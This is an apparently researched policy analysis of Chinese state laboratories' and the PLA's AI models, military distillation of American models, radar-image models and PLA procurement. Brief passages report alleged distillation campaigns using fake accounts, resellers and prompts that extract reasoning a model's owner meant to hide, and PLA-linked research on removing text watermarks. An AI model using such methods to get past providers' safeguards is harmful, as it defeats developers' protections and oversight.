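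The very large margins in science probably reflect specialized training in part. For the biology benchmark, the Shanghai researchers trained their model on the same underlying dataset as a specialist model for those tasks. General models from Moonshot or Google had mostly not been trained on tasks such as predicting a protein's stability from its amino acid sequence, and would probably do much better with the same training. The score of 52.5 against 10.7 is therefore good evidence that the lab has built a useful tool for biologists, but rather weak evidence that it knows how to build a more intelligent model.

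The lab is still using Alibaba's work. InternLM's *Intern-S2-Preview* describes a successor with only 35 billion parameters, which was trained further from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and roughly matches the trillion-parameter Intern-S1-Pro on several core science tasks. A larger version, with 397 billion parameters, followed in August. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) presents it as a system that carries out scientific work in many steps. It may well have a Qwen base too, since the smaller version does. If a model can do as well as one almost thirty times its size, the lab's advantage lies in its scientific data and exercises, and a better base from Alibaba would help it more than a bigger model of its own.

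### Science models in Beijing and Hangzhou

The Chinese Academy of Sciences took a similar approach. Twelve of its institutes, including the Institute of Automation, built ScienceOne, a research model that can read spectra and waveforms as well as text. The academy's announcement, *China Unveils the ScienceOne AI Model to Accelerate Scientific Research* (2025), describes the model as built on China's open-source foundation models, without naming them. ScienceOne also uses foreign tools such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. According to the academy, one agent based on ScienceOne searches 170 million scientific publications and cuts the time for a literature review from several days to 20 minutes.

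A second version came out in July 2026. Xinhua's *China Launches Upgraded ScienceOne Omni Scientific Foundation Model* (2026) reports that the developers wrote 8 million examples of scientific reasoning for more than 200 tasks, and used scientific computers to run simulations of molecules and turn the results into training data. This is a sensible use of resources that the academy has and Moonshot lacks. The academy's institutes also sell to the military, so work of this kind could reach the PLA. But ScienceOne is unlikely to beat the companies' models, because it is built on weights published by those companies or by another developer.

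State laboratories also do basic research. *SpikingBrain* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes large models inspired by the way neurons in the brain fire. Such designs could eventually prove useful, but they would have to work at very large scale to compete with DeepSeek's models.

Zhejiang Lab is harder to classify as state or private, because Alibaba was one of its founders. China Daily's *Zhejiang sets up new AI research lab* (2017) listed the company among the lab's investors, but in 2023 Yicai Global named only the province and Zhejiang University as its backers. In July of that year, the province chose Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba's cloud business, to direct the lab and its 2,200 employees. Alibaba's funding may matter less to the lab than it did in 2017, but the company's former employees are clearly still important there. No one has shown that these ties entitle the lab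 to Alibaba's unreleased models.

Zhejiang Lab has put its effort into science. In January 2026, it and BGI Research, the research arm of a genetics company, released Genos-10B, a 10-billion-parameter model trained on human genomes. The model is meant to help interpret the more than 98 percent of the genome that does not code for proteins, according to the Hangzhou government's *Zhejiang Lab, BGI launch Genos-10B to decode genome's 'dark matter'* (2026). Slides that Zhejiang Lab (2026) presented in March list a general science model, as well as GeoGPT for geology and OneAstronomy for astronomy. The slides' examples of AI from Hangzhou are Qwen and DeepSeek.

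Zhejiang Lab's most unusual project is the Three-Body Computing Constellation, a set of satellites that process data in orbit. An ordinary observation satellite has to send its images to a ground station over a connection that is slow and often unavailable. A satellite that can analyze images itself needs to send only the results. The first twelve satellites were launched in May 2025 with a combined speed of about 5 million billion operations per second. That is one two-hundredth of Cloud Brain II's target, so the constellation won't be used to train large language models soon. It could still give the lab a lead in a specialized system, and quickly identifying objects in images from orbit has fairly obvious military uses.

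### The state telecom operators

China Telecom is the clearest exception to this borrowing. It trains large general-purpose models from scratch on Chinese chips. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) thanks Huawei's engineers for their help with the Ascend cluster. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which covers the next series, has Huawei staff as co-authors. It describes models with 105 billion, 438 billion and 1.1 trillion parameters, the largest of which was trained on 8,192 Ascend devices.

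*TeleChat to Xing4* (November 2026) describes China Telecom's latest model series, Xing 4. The main model has 285 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active for each token, and was trained on 8,192 Ascend 910C cards. At the speeds used earlier, that many cards could repeat DeepSeek-V3's final training run in about 18 days. China Telecom has also released a smaller model in the series, with 29 billion parameters, and is training one with about a trillion.

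Xing 4's weights are China Telecom's own, but many of the ideas come from private companies. The model uses two of DeepSeek's methods for handling long texts more efficiently. One compresses the information the model stores about earlier text, and the other has it use only part of that information. China Telecom also plans to add a method from Zhipu. Borrowing published designs is normal, and the private companies do it to each other, but it does make China Telecom a follower.

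It's less clear how good the models are. *TeleChat to Xing4* is mostly about making training fast on Huawei's hardware, and its measurements are of throughput and delay. This suggests that training speed is a priority for the company, but it doesn't prove that the model is weak. Still, if the model had beaten Kimi K3, the state-owned company would presumably have publicized the result.

| Model | Institution | Date | Parameters (active per token) | Starting point | Chips |
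|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | Peng Cheng Lab and Huawei | 2021 | 207 billion (all) | From scratch | Ascend 910 |
| PengCheng.Mind | Peng Cheng Lab | About 2023 | 201 billion (all) | Developed from PanGu-α | Ascend 910A |
| Intern-S1 | Shanghai AI Lab | 2025 | 241 billion (28 billion) | Alibaba's Qwen3-235B | Probably Nvidia |
| ScienceOne | Chinese Academy of Sciences | 2025 | Unknown | Chinese open models | Unknown |
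| Kaiyuan-2B | Tsinghua and Peng Cheng Lab | 2025 | 2 billion (all) | From scratch, modified Qwen3 design | Ascend 910A |
| Genos-10B | Zhejiang Lab and BGI Research | 2026 | 10 billion | Unknown | Unknown |
| Intern-S1-Pro | Shanghai AI Lab | 2026 | 1 trillion (22 billion) | Intern-S1, so indirectly Qwen | Unknown |
| Xing 4 | China Telecom | 2026 | 285 billion (17 billion) | From scratch, partly DeepSeek's design | Ascend 910C |

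### Why the laboratories fell behind

Chinese chips have made training harder for at least one state laboratory. The Ascend 910A, which Peng Cheng Lab was still using for Kaiyuan-2B, can only do its fast arithmetic in a 16-bit format whose largest number is about 65,000. Luo and colleagues found in a test that some of the values inside a model grew past 10,000 after a trillion tokens. To avoid overflow, the training software scaled its numbers down, but this made many of the small corrections from which the model learns too small for the format to hold, which can cause training to fail. They fixed the problem by adding steps that keep the values within bounds, but a company with newer Nvidia chips would not have had it.

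Huawei's record fits the same explanation. It had the same chips as Peng Cheng Lab, and its Pangu models also lost prominence. In June 2026 Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business and took over the models in autumn 2025, admitted that they had not performed well enough, according to Digitimes. Huawei is a private company, so private ownership was evidently not enough to keep Pangu competitive.

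Shanghai AI Lab's experience suggests that chips alone don't explain state laboratories' difficulties. *Intern-S1* doesn't name its hardware, but the training software it lists includes FlashAttention-3, which its developers wrote for Nvidia's Hopper chips. The lab therefore seems to have had good American chips, yet it still started from Qwen. China Telecom had to use Huawei chips but trained its model from scratch. By 2026, chip constraints seem to hinder state laboratories without preventing them from building models.

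Pay and recruitment are harder to judge. A state laboratory can't give researchers shares in itself, which must put it at a disadvantage when companies such as Zhipu and MiniMax are selling theirs on the stock market. Some researchers do seem to be moving toward the companies. Researchers from Tsinghua founded Zhipu, which now makes the GLM models that the university helped to develop. The Kaiyuan-2B report lists twelve authors, of whom eight give Tsinghua as an affiliation and four give Peng Cheng Lab, which suggests that the lab depends on the university for a good part of the work. But these are anecdotes, and Wang Jian's appointment in Hangzhou is one in the opposite direction. Without figures for salaries and departures, it's not possible to say how much of the gap pay and recruitment explain.

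The laboratories also have goals other than building the most capable model. Peng Cheng Laboratory hopes that PengCheng.Mind will be a "seed application" for the China Computing Network, according to the model's page, attracting researchers and companies and helping Chinese hardware and software to develop. By that standard, a model that used thousands of Ascend chips for weeks was a success whether or not anyone preferred it to DeepSeek. In 2020, well before ChatGPT made chatbots a national priority, Zhejiang Lab's projects were about computing power, energy efficiency and security, according to Xinhua's *Zhejiang Lab launches key intelligent computing projects* (2020). If a lab exists to supply infrastructure and scientific tools, its models will score poorly on general benchmarks even if it does its job well.

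This explanation is right for Zhejiang Lab, but it gives some of the other labs too much credit. Shanghai AI Lab had its own general-purpose model in 2023, but by 2025 it was building science models on top of Qwen. Peng Cheng Lab went from building China's largest language model to building a 2-billion-parameter one for academics. Both changes look at least partly like a retreat to areas where the companies weren't competing.

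State laboratories' retreat from training their own general models may have been sensible. Once Alibaba gives away a model that took 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a state laboratory gains little from using as much compute to make another. The Shanghai researchers also found that a strong general base helps with narrow tasks. Intern-S1-Pro averaged 52 on 21 biological tasks, against 39 for a smaller specialist model trained on the same data. So even a lab that cares only about science does best to start with the most capable model it can get, which since about 2024 has usually been a company's. Free weights probably explain more of the current pattern than either chips or pay. Relying on companies' weights could become awkward, since Alibaba has already withheld those of Qwen3-Max.

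### Where state laboratories lead

State laboratories' models are strong on some scientific tasks. Intern-S1-Pro outscored every company model in its comparison, including the American ones, on six of the nine science benchmarks. It is also good at reading signals that change over time, such as heart rhythms, brain waves and animal calls. On one task involving biological sounds or signals, it scored 88 out of 100, while the best of the other models tested scored 18. Those other models were small or older ones, such as GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3. Few companies have built a component for this kind of data.

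Outside AI models, the laboratories' best work may be in hardware and communications. In February 2026, a joint doctoral student of Peking University and Peng Cheng Lab was first author of a paper in *Nature* on optical chips that link fiber and wireless networks over a very wide range of frequencies, according to Peking University. Other examples are Zhejiang Lab's satellites and China Telecom's experience training models on thousands of Ascend chips. That experience would be valuable if American chips became unavailable.

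Most of these strengths are in specialized systems. They may matter for military purposes because radar returns and sonar recordings are also signals that change over time. But a good model of marmoset calls would need more work to become a good sonar classifier. On satellite images, the benchmark in the table closest to intelligence work, Intern-S1-Pro led Alibaba's model by only 1.6 points.

Unreleased models could change the ranking somewhat, and China Telecom's trillion-parameter model is the most likely to do so. If the company ran its 8,192 cards for three months at 35 percent utilization, the training run would use about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than Epoch's speculative estimate for Qwen3-Max. That would be enough to train a model comparable to what Alibaba was selling in September 2025, or a better one with 2026 methods. To pass Kimi K3, China Telecom would also need data and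 training methods as good as Moonshot's, and Moonshot presumably has an unreleased model too.

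## What published military research reveals

The PLA's institutes don't seem to have released a general-purpose model that outsiders could test against Kimi or Qwen. Their researchers do publish papers and file patents, and much of this work on language AI relies on models that companies built, including American ones. In radar, however, researchers at a PLA university have built one of the best published models in the world.

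### How distillation works

Several of the language papers are about distillation. Developers write or collect prompts and send them to a strong model, the teacher, usually through a paid online service. They save the answers, along with any reasoning the teacher shows, and throw out or correct the bad ones. They then train a smaller model, the student, to write the same answers. The student runs on their own machines, so they no longer need the teacher.

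The training itself is ordinary next-token prediction. For a prompt x and a teacher's answer made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the developers adjust the student's weights to reduce

loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability the student gives to the teacher's next token. The loss is low when the student finds every word of the teacher's answer likely. The developers need only the teacher's text for this, and never see its weights.

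In *Distilled GPT for Source Code Summarization*, Su and McMillan (2023) of the University of Notre Dame give a simple example. They used the same prompt each time to have OpenAI's GPT-3.5 describe 2.15 million pieces of Java code in one sentence each. They trained small models on the descriptions and recommended one with 350 million parameters, which runs on a single graphics card. Human raters preferred GPT-3.5's descriptions to the original programmers' in 80 percent of comparisons, so GPT-3.5 was a better source of training data than the people who wrote the code.

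For one piece of code, a student trained on the programmers' descriptions wrote only "simulate the simulation". The student trained on GPT-3.5's descriptions wrote a full, mostly sensible sentence but misstated when the program would report an error.

Distillation saves much work. It also saves computing power, the American think tank CNAS (2026) notes, because the teacher's owner supplies the machines that generate the data. It can take little data. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages for further training of an Alibaba model, according to a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

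The main drawback of distillation is a loss of breadth. A student model can match its teacher on the task it was trained on, but Su and McMillan warn that small models trained to copy everything ChatGPT does tend to fail on prompts unlike those in their training data. The student can also pick up the teacher's mistakes, and it doesn't improve when the teacher's owner releases a better model. The student's developer may also lose access to the teacher. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that distilled models' abilities may not last as American companies get better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

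### Military papers that use American models

Two investigations of China's use of distillation for military purposes came out within a day of each other in July 2026. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026), written for Reuters, drew on more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026), written for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, reviewed dozens of papers from 2024 to 2026. Both relied on public documents, so they could cover only what the researchers and their censors were willing to publish.

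The best-documented case is from PLA Unit 96941 in Beijing, which Cheung thinks may belong to the Rocket Force because of its number. *Code summarization based on large model knowledge distillation* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports using GPT-3.5's outputs to train an open-source model to describe computer code. The researchers did this because many organizations can't accept sending their code to an untrusted third party. With this method, called distillation, developers can send GPT-3.5 harmless public code and then run the newly trained model on their own code.

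The unit's abstract follows Su and McMillan's almost sentence by sentence. Both projects use the same teacher model and a student model with 350 million parameters. The paper is good evidence that the unit wanted a private coding tool, but it is weak evidence of original skill because it seems largely to repeat a two-year-old project from an American university.

The other cases are also fairly modest. Researchers at the North University of China, which has its roots in the arms industry, distilled Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, into a classifier for monitoring social media. A team from Xidian University and a laboratory of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force, had OpenAI's InstructGPT write eight responses to each question and corrected the weaker ones by hand. NUDT and the Academy of Military Sciences have used distillation to shrink vision models to fit on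 drones and ships, which needn't involve an American model.

Some of Cheung's examples are about attack and concealment. Researchers linked to the PLA Cyberspace Force studied how to remove watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns that a company can put in its model's text. These patterns can carry over to another model trained on that text. If the researchers succeeded, outsiders would find it harder to tell where a Chinese model's abilities came from.

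The finding that Chinese military researchers use American models is well supported, but some of the individual cases need checking. Cheung seems to have mixed up three of the notes. One of these, the note for the Claude classifier, cites a paper about attacks on military command systems. The note for Unit 96941 is correct, and the paper's abstract supports Cheung's account.

### Patents and ChatBIT

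The pattern is older than these two investigations and goes beyond distillation. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for the security company Recorded Future, examined patent applications, procurement records, military newspapers and academic papers on AI for intelligence work. Haver concluded that the PLA and the defense industry had very likely adapted foreign models from Meta, OpenAI and the BigScience research project, as well as Chinese ones from DeepSeek, Zhipu, Alibaba and Tsinghua. The PLA's patents cover tasks such as writing reports from public sources and processing satellite images.

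A patent application describes a system that the PLA may never build. Haver didn't test the technical claims and warns that developers and sellers of these tools have reason to exaggerate. The study is better evidence of what the PLA wants and what it has available than of how well its tools perform.

The best-known example is ChatBIT, a model for analyzing military information from public sources. In June 2024, researchers from two institutes of the Academy of Military Sciences and two civilian universities described building it from Meta's Llama 13B. They suggested it could help with intelligence analysis, planning, training and command decisions. Meta's models of that size date from 2023, and by mid-2024 both Meta and Alibaba were offering much larger and better ones for free. ChatBIT was therefore well behind the best free models when it became public, and it is now mainly of historical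 interest.

The most ambitious plan in Haver's study is in a December 2024 patent application from a state-owned defense research institute. The institute proposed training a military language model on public information, reports from human sources, intercepted signals, satellite imagery and technical intelligence. If it worked, the model would give the state a lead over companies, because no company has access to all of this data.

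In November 2023, researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences complained that no language model existed specifically for intelligence on defense technology, that there was too little suitable text to train one, and that state secrets were hard to use for training. A language model can repeat its training text, so anyone allowed to use a model trained on secrets might be able to extract them. The PLA could build a separate model for each level of clearance, but each would then have less data. Better base models have since made a small amount of specialized data go further, but the secrecy problem remains.

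### Do researchers who borrow models lack better ones?

Researchers at a PLA unit, the Academy of Military Sciences, the defense industry and universities with military ties have all used borrowed models, so the pattern is hard to attribute to one badly equipped office. It suggests, but does not prove, that the PLA has nothing better. Unit 96941's case is particularly strong evidence because, if its members had had a strong military model on their own network, they could have used it as the teacher or asked it to describe their code, and would not have needed OpenAI.

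No military paper from 2026 seems to describe NUDT or any other PLA body training a large general-purpose model from scratch, though NUDT publishes plenty of other AI research. Secrecy could explain this, but laboratories usually train smaller models before a large one, as Peng Cheng Lab did with PanGu-α before PengCheng.Mind, and hiding all of those as well would take some discipline.

The papers are also old by the standards of the field. Cheung estimates that one to two years pass between the work and its publication, so most of the experiments used models from 2023 and 2024. Cheung therefore treats them as a lower bound on Chinese capabilities. They are weak evidence of what a PLA laboratory had in late 2026, when it could download models far better than GPT-3.5 for free.

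Secrecy also affects which papers appear. Researchers with access to a classified model probably couldn't publish work based on it, so even if such a model existed, most published papers would still come from people who used other models. Academics may also choose GPT-3.5 because reviewers know it, or because they need a quick publication for a degree or promotion. An operational unit might use quite different tools. Unit 96941 is a partial exception because it is a numbered unit and not a university, but it may have its own research staff.

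Papers like Unit 96941's would be surprising if the PLA had widely shared an excellent model in 2023, so they are decent evidence that it had not. But if a single program had kept such a model to itself, the same papers would have appeared anyway, so they are almost no evidence against that possibility.

Strong companies also distill models, so distillation alone is not a sign of weakness. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) gave the example of Google, which distills its largest Gemini models into the cheaper Flash series. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to CyberScoop, the agencies called this "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

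The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies behind the advisory allege DeepSeek has targeted Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models since late 2024, and that Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. The agencies say the campaigns used fake accounts, resellers that hide where requests come from, and prompts that get a model to write out reasoning its owner meant to keep hidden. They think the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns, but do not allege that it directed them.

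None of the six companies responded to requests for comment. China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers worldwide use (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). In July the ministry had accused many American companies of distilling Chinese models (CNA, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*, 2026).

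It is less clear how much distillation has helped the companies. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Chan similarly testified to a House committee in April 2026 that distillation improves models only to a limited extent and that Chinese laboratories' published innovations are real. The technical evidence fits this view better, because Moonshot and DeepSeek had to design and train large models before they could make much use of a teacher model's answers.

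The American agencies accuse the Chinese companies of distilling broad skills, such as reasoning and programming, from the newest models into large models of their own. The military papers mostly describe distilling one narrow skill from an old or cheap teacher into a student that fits on modest hardware. That looks like the work of small groups with small budgets. If the PLA's best AI specialists are working on a frontier model, they are not writing these papers.

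### Radar images

The military researchers are much closer to the state of the art in recognizing objects in radar images. Synthetic aperture radar makes images from microwave echoes, so it works at night and through cloud. The images look little like photographs. Echoes from the same patch of ground interfere with one another and produce grainy noise called speckle, and a tank can look quite different when imaged from another side.

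SARATR-X, from a group at China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), is a general model for radar images. *On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery* (Inkawhich, 2025), by a researcher at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, calls it the newest and most capable radar-image model its author knew of. The paper compares SARATR-X with other models on ten vehicle-identification tasks. In this test, each model turns images into lists of numbers, and a simple program gives a new image the label of the labeled image whose numbers are closest.

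| Model | Developer | Parameters | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, largest version | Meta | 6.7 billion | 34.4 |
| SARATR-X | NUDT group | 66 million | 44.6 |
| SAR-SimCLR | Inkawhich, earlier work | 11 million | 60.3 |
| AFRL-DINOv2, without NUDT group's images | US Air Force Research Laboratory | 86 million | 61.6 |
| AFRL-DINOv2, with NUDT group's images | US Air Force Research Laboratory | 86 million | 79.6 |

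NUDT's model, SARATR-X, beat a Meta model a hundred times its size because it was trained on radar images, while Meta's was trained on pictures from the web. The Air Force laboratory then did even better by further training an older Meta model on about 110,000 radar images. This comparison is somewhat unfair to SARATR-X, which learned by filling in hidden parts of images. Models trained that way usually need more adjustment to each task than this simple test allows.

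Chinese data contributed a lot to the result in the last row. The same NUDT group published ATRNet-STAR, a large collection of radar images of cars, buses, trucks and other vehicles, which the US Air Force could download. The American laboratory's average rose by 18 points when it added some of these images to its training data. Seven of the ten tasks come from that collection, which inflates the gain. But accuracy also rose from 59.5 to 72.9 percent on one of the other three, which involves recognizing military vehicles such as tanks and contains no Chinese images.

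NUDT researchers have since contributed to a long survey of the field, *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025). *SARATR-X-v2* (2026) introduced a successor model that learns to predict stable shapes at several scales, which speckle disturbs less than it disturbs raw pixels.

In November 2026 a state radar institute in Nanjing used the American method. In *XuanJian-DINOSAR*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) also started from Meta's older model, DINOv2, and trained it further on more than 360,000 public radar images. They added a step that covers one of two copies of an image in artificial speckle and trains the model to describe each small patch the same way in both. They report the best results so far on most of their measures, one of which uses the institute's own dataset.

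Even here, a military supplier built on an American company's weights. The resulting system can still be the best one for the job, and training it needn't take much computing power. By the usual rule of thumb, the Air Force laboratory's training took less than 10¹⁹ FLOP. That is a few millionths of what DeepSeek-V3's training took, and Cloud Brain II could do it in under a minute.

The published models don't show what secret data would add, because their training images are mostly public. NUDT may well have a similar collection of images of tanks and missile launchers that it hasn't released. An AI company could buy satellite radar images, but it would struggle to get thousands of labeled images of a foreign air-defense system from every angle.

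### Electronic warfare, undersea sensing and swarms

The data advantage is probably larger in electronic warfare. A system that identifies an enemy radar from its pulses needs recordings of that radar, which military ships, aircraft and satellites collect by operating near it. No private company has a comparable archive, and a language model trained on the web has learned almost nothing about the subject. Similarly, a sonar classifier that tells a submarine from a fishing boat needs recordings of submarines, which navies keep secret.

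In both fields the PLA and its suppliers are almost certainly ahead of China's AI companies, largely by default. It is much harder to say whether they are ahead of the United States. The US Navy has been recording submarines since early in the Cold War, so it may well have more data than China. Good published results wouldn't settle the question, because neither side tests its classifiers on the other's secret recordings.

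Drone swarms depend less on secret archives because developers can produce much of the training data themselves, by flying drones or simulating them. A company with good engineers can do this as well as an army can. The military's advantage is its access to weapons, test ranges and realistic jamming. But the PLA hasn't fought a major war since 1979, so it has much less combat experience with drones than Russia or Ukraine. Film of hundreds of drones flying in formation is weak evidence either way, since light-show companies do the same with preprogrammed flight paths. A better test would be whether the drones can divide up targets and keep working after losing contact with their operators and some of the other drones.

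## What the military buys from outside

State-owned companies receive most of the money the PLA pays its regular AI suppliers. They mostly sell specialized systems, such as command software and drones. When a unit wants a language model, it tends to ask by name for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen or another company's model, and a private contractor usually installs it.

We know this from the PLA's procurement platform, where units post requests for bids and later announce the winners. The platform leaves out classified purchases, so the record is incomplete, probably most of all for the most sensitive systems.

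### Who wins the contracts

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a 2025 CSET study by McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, analyzed 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024. It found 1,560 winners and looked more closely at the 338 that won at least two contracts. Of these, 243 are what the study calls nontraditional vendors, companies that don't report state ownership.

| Type of winner | Contracts won | Total value | Average value |
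|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | About 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Companies with no reported state ownership | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Research institutions | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

The values cover only contracts with a published price, about three-quarters of the total. The number of contracts for state-owned enterprises is an estimate from the study's other figures. Dividing the $242.9 million total value of their priced contracts by the $747,340 average gives 325 contracts, and the estimate also accounts for the 21 percent of these enterprises' contracts that had no published price.

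State-owned enterprises lead by value because they win the big contracts. One of CETC's institutes in Nanjing won $5.1 million, as much as thirty average contracts for private vendors, to build a system for collecting and using large amounts of data. PIESAT, a listed company that works with satellite data, won $222,111 for a virtual trainer for drone operators. Research institutes and laboratories like the one in Nanjing received $132.9 million, more than half of the state-owned enterprises' total. They have long experience with the military command systems that any new system has to connect to. A small firm can more easily supply a drone or a single piece of software.

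Private vendors seem to compete well. They won 61 percent of the contracts for which the notices list them as bidders, compared with 63 percent for state-owned enterprises. But each notice lists only the three most competitive bidders, so a firm that usually came fifth would rarely be counted.

The state's lead by value may also be smaller than it looks. The three groups in the table received $387 million of the $535.5 million in published prices. The other $148 million went to roughly 1,200 organizations that won a single contract each, which the study didn't sort by ownership. If all of that went to private companies, their total would be $249 million, slightly more than the state-owned enterprises' $243 million. That assumption is extreme, since some of the single-contract winners must be universities or state firms. But three-quarters of the organizations with two to nine contracts are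 private vendors, so much of the $148 million probably went to private vendors too.

It is hard to say how private these vendors are. The most successful, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts, including one for a speech-processing and translation system and one for decision-support software. Its former parent, iFlytek, reportedly sold its shares in 2021, but the ultimate owners after the sale were iFlytek executives. Sichuan Tengden sold the Rocket Force a combat drone, the TB-001, in one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying a complete weapon. The company's founder came from a state aircraft design institute, and two regional governments have invested in it. McFaul and colleagues relied on what companies report about themselves, and they acknowledge that many of the vendors almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state.

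These vendors are also not the companies that make China's best models. Only five of the 338 suppliers have their headquarters in Zhejiang, the home province of Alibaba and DeepSeek. Most are small, and two-thirds of the private vendors were founded after 2010. The large number of private suppliers shows that the PLA makes many small purchases from small firms, but it is not, by itself, evidence that the PLA uses private companies' best AI.

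The sums are small too. If the contracts without prices were similar in value to the rest, the two-year total would be about $730 million. Tencent alone spent roughly six times that much on capital investments in the first quarter of 2026. Public contracts on this scale could not pay for a program to overtake the leading companies, so if the PLA has such a program, the money comes from elsewhere.

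Even the $730 million includes much that few people would call AI. McFaul and colleagues counted anything that might involve the development or use of AI, including autonomous vehicles, virtual reality and data labeling. They searched project titles for words such as "data", "server" and "experiment", although a language model also checked each notice and a person settled any disagreement. But they left out all medical systems. For *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025), the Dutch-based data company Datenna used a narrower search, for two Chinese words for "smart", and found 1,617 tenders since 2020, far fewer than McFaul and colleagues found in two years. The trend within one dataset is more informative than the total. The PLA published 1,039 AI-related awards between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of about a fifth.

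### What the PLA asks for

Requests for bids give more detail than award notices. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 requests from the same two years, focusing on command, intelligence, cyber operations and targeting.

Many of the requests are for software that helps officers make decisions. One unit wanted a system to predict how certain kinds of events would develop, and another wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Many militaries want such tools, but according to Probasco and colleagues, the PLA also hopes the tools will make up for weaknesses it sees in its own officers.

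The PLA also wants AI to find and track targets, especially American ships and submarines. Units asked for AI to recognize submarines from sonar, guide torpedoes to their targets, and combine data from several sensors to track ships. Others wanted algorithms to calculate satellite orbits. These are specialized systems, for which military data matters most, and the requests make it less likely that the PLA is satisfied with what it has. They don't show that it is behind, since even a navy with an excellent sonar classifier would presumably want a better one.

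A third large group of requests is for tools to influence people. One unit asked for a deepfake system that could replace faces in videos, with a library of video, sound and text in at least ten languages. Another wanted portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet. Other requests were for tools to detect deepfakes, including one for four detection models and three sets of test data.

Companies already sell much of what these systems would need, such as translation, speech recognition and video generation. This is probably why the requests are so open. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA published such specific descriptions of sensitive projects to attract companies outside the arms industry.

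Most of the requests have small budgets and deadlines of three to six months. In that time, a contractor can adapt an existing model but could hardly collect data, train a large model from scratch and deliver a finished system. The requests therefore look like experiments with technology that is already available. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons, which the PLA presumably buys in other ways. They don't cite individual documents because the requests are sensitive and no longer online, so other researchers can't easily check the quotations.

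### Which models the PLA names

Two reviews published in October 2025 found that the PLA favored DeepSeek's models. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reported dozens of procurement documents from the previous six months that explicitly called for tools based on them. Private companies had won most of the contracts. Reuters found a dozen tenders that indicated the use of DeepSeek and one that mentioned Qwen, though it couldn't verify all the tenders Jamestown had seen.

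The dozens of documents that name DeepSeek account for, on any reasonable estimate, a tiny fraction of what the PLA buys. Jamestown says the platform publishes about 25,000 notices a day, but that figure may be too high or count something else, because at that rate Datenna's 850,000 records since 2020 would cover only about five weeks.

By 2026 the PLA was naming more models. The best evidence is in the *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), which the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published in November. The investigation began in April and looked mainly at how American companies obtain Chinese open-weight models and build them into their products. The committees' Republican chairmen concluded that American companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best. They also described free release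 as a deliberate Chinese strategy, supported by state policy and money, to make other countries dependent. They drew on hearings, classified briefings and agency advisories, according to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, and put some of their material in a classified annex.

The table below lists several military notices described in IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) and two that CSET researchers McFaul and Bresnick report in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. It leaves out notices about cyber operations.

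| Date of notice | What the unit wanted | Models named |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model for a military office network, to adapt for local use | Zhipu's GLM |
| May 2025 | Chips for research on electromagnetic and infrared modeling | DeepSeek-70B, Qwen-32B |
| August 2025 | Translation, document writing, and analysis of flight paths and images | DeepSeek |
| January 2026 | Servers for a command information system | Qwen and DeepSeek |
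| May 2026 | Tools for writing software and building AI agents, without internet access | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax |
| July 2026 | Help with medical records and clinical decisions | DeepSeek or Qwen |

All the models in the table come from companies, even the ones for a command system. None comes from Peng Cheng Lab, Shanghai AI Laboratory or China Telecom. This is fairly strong evidence that ordinary PLA units don't have a better general-purpose model from the state. McFaul and Bresnick, who have read thousands of these documents, write that to their knowledge China's leading commercial laboratories, not the government, are building the country's most capable models. But they were looking for commercial models, and a unit could install a state laboratory's model without asking for bids.

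The notices also show that the PLA isn't committed to one developer. A unit that wants four model families to run on the same network can switch when one overtakes another.

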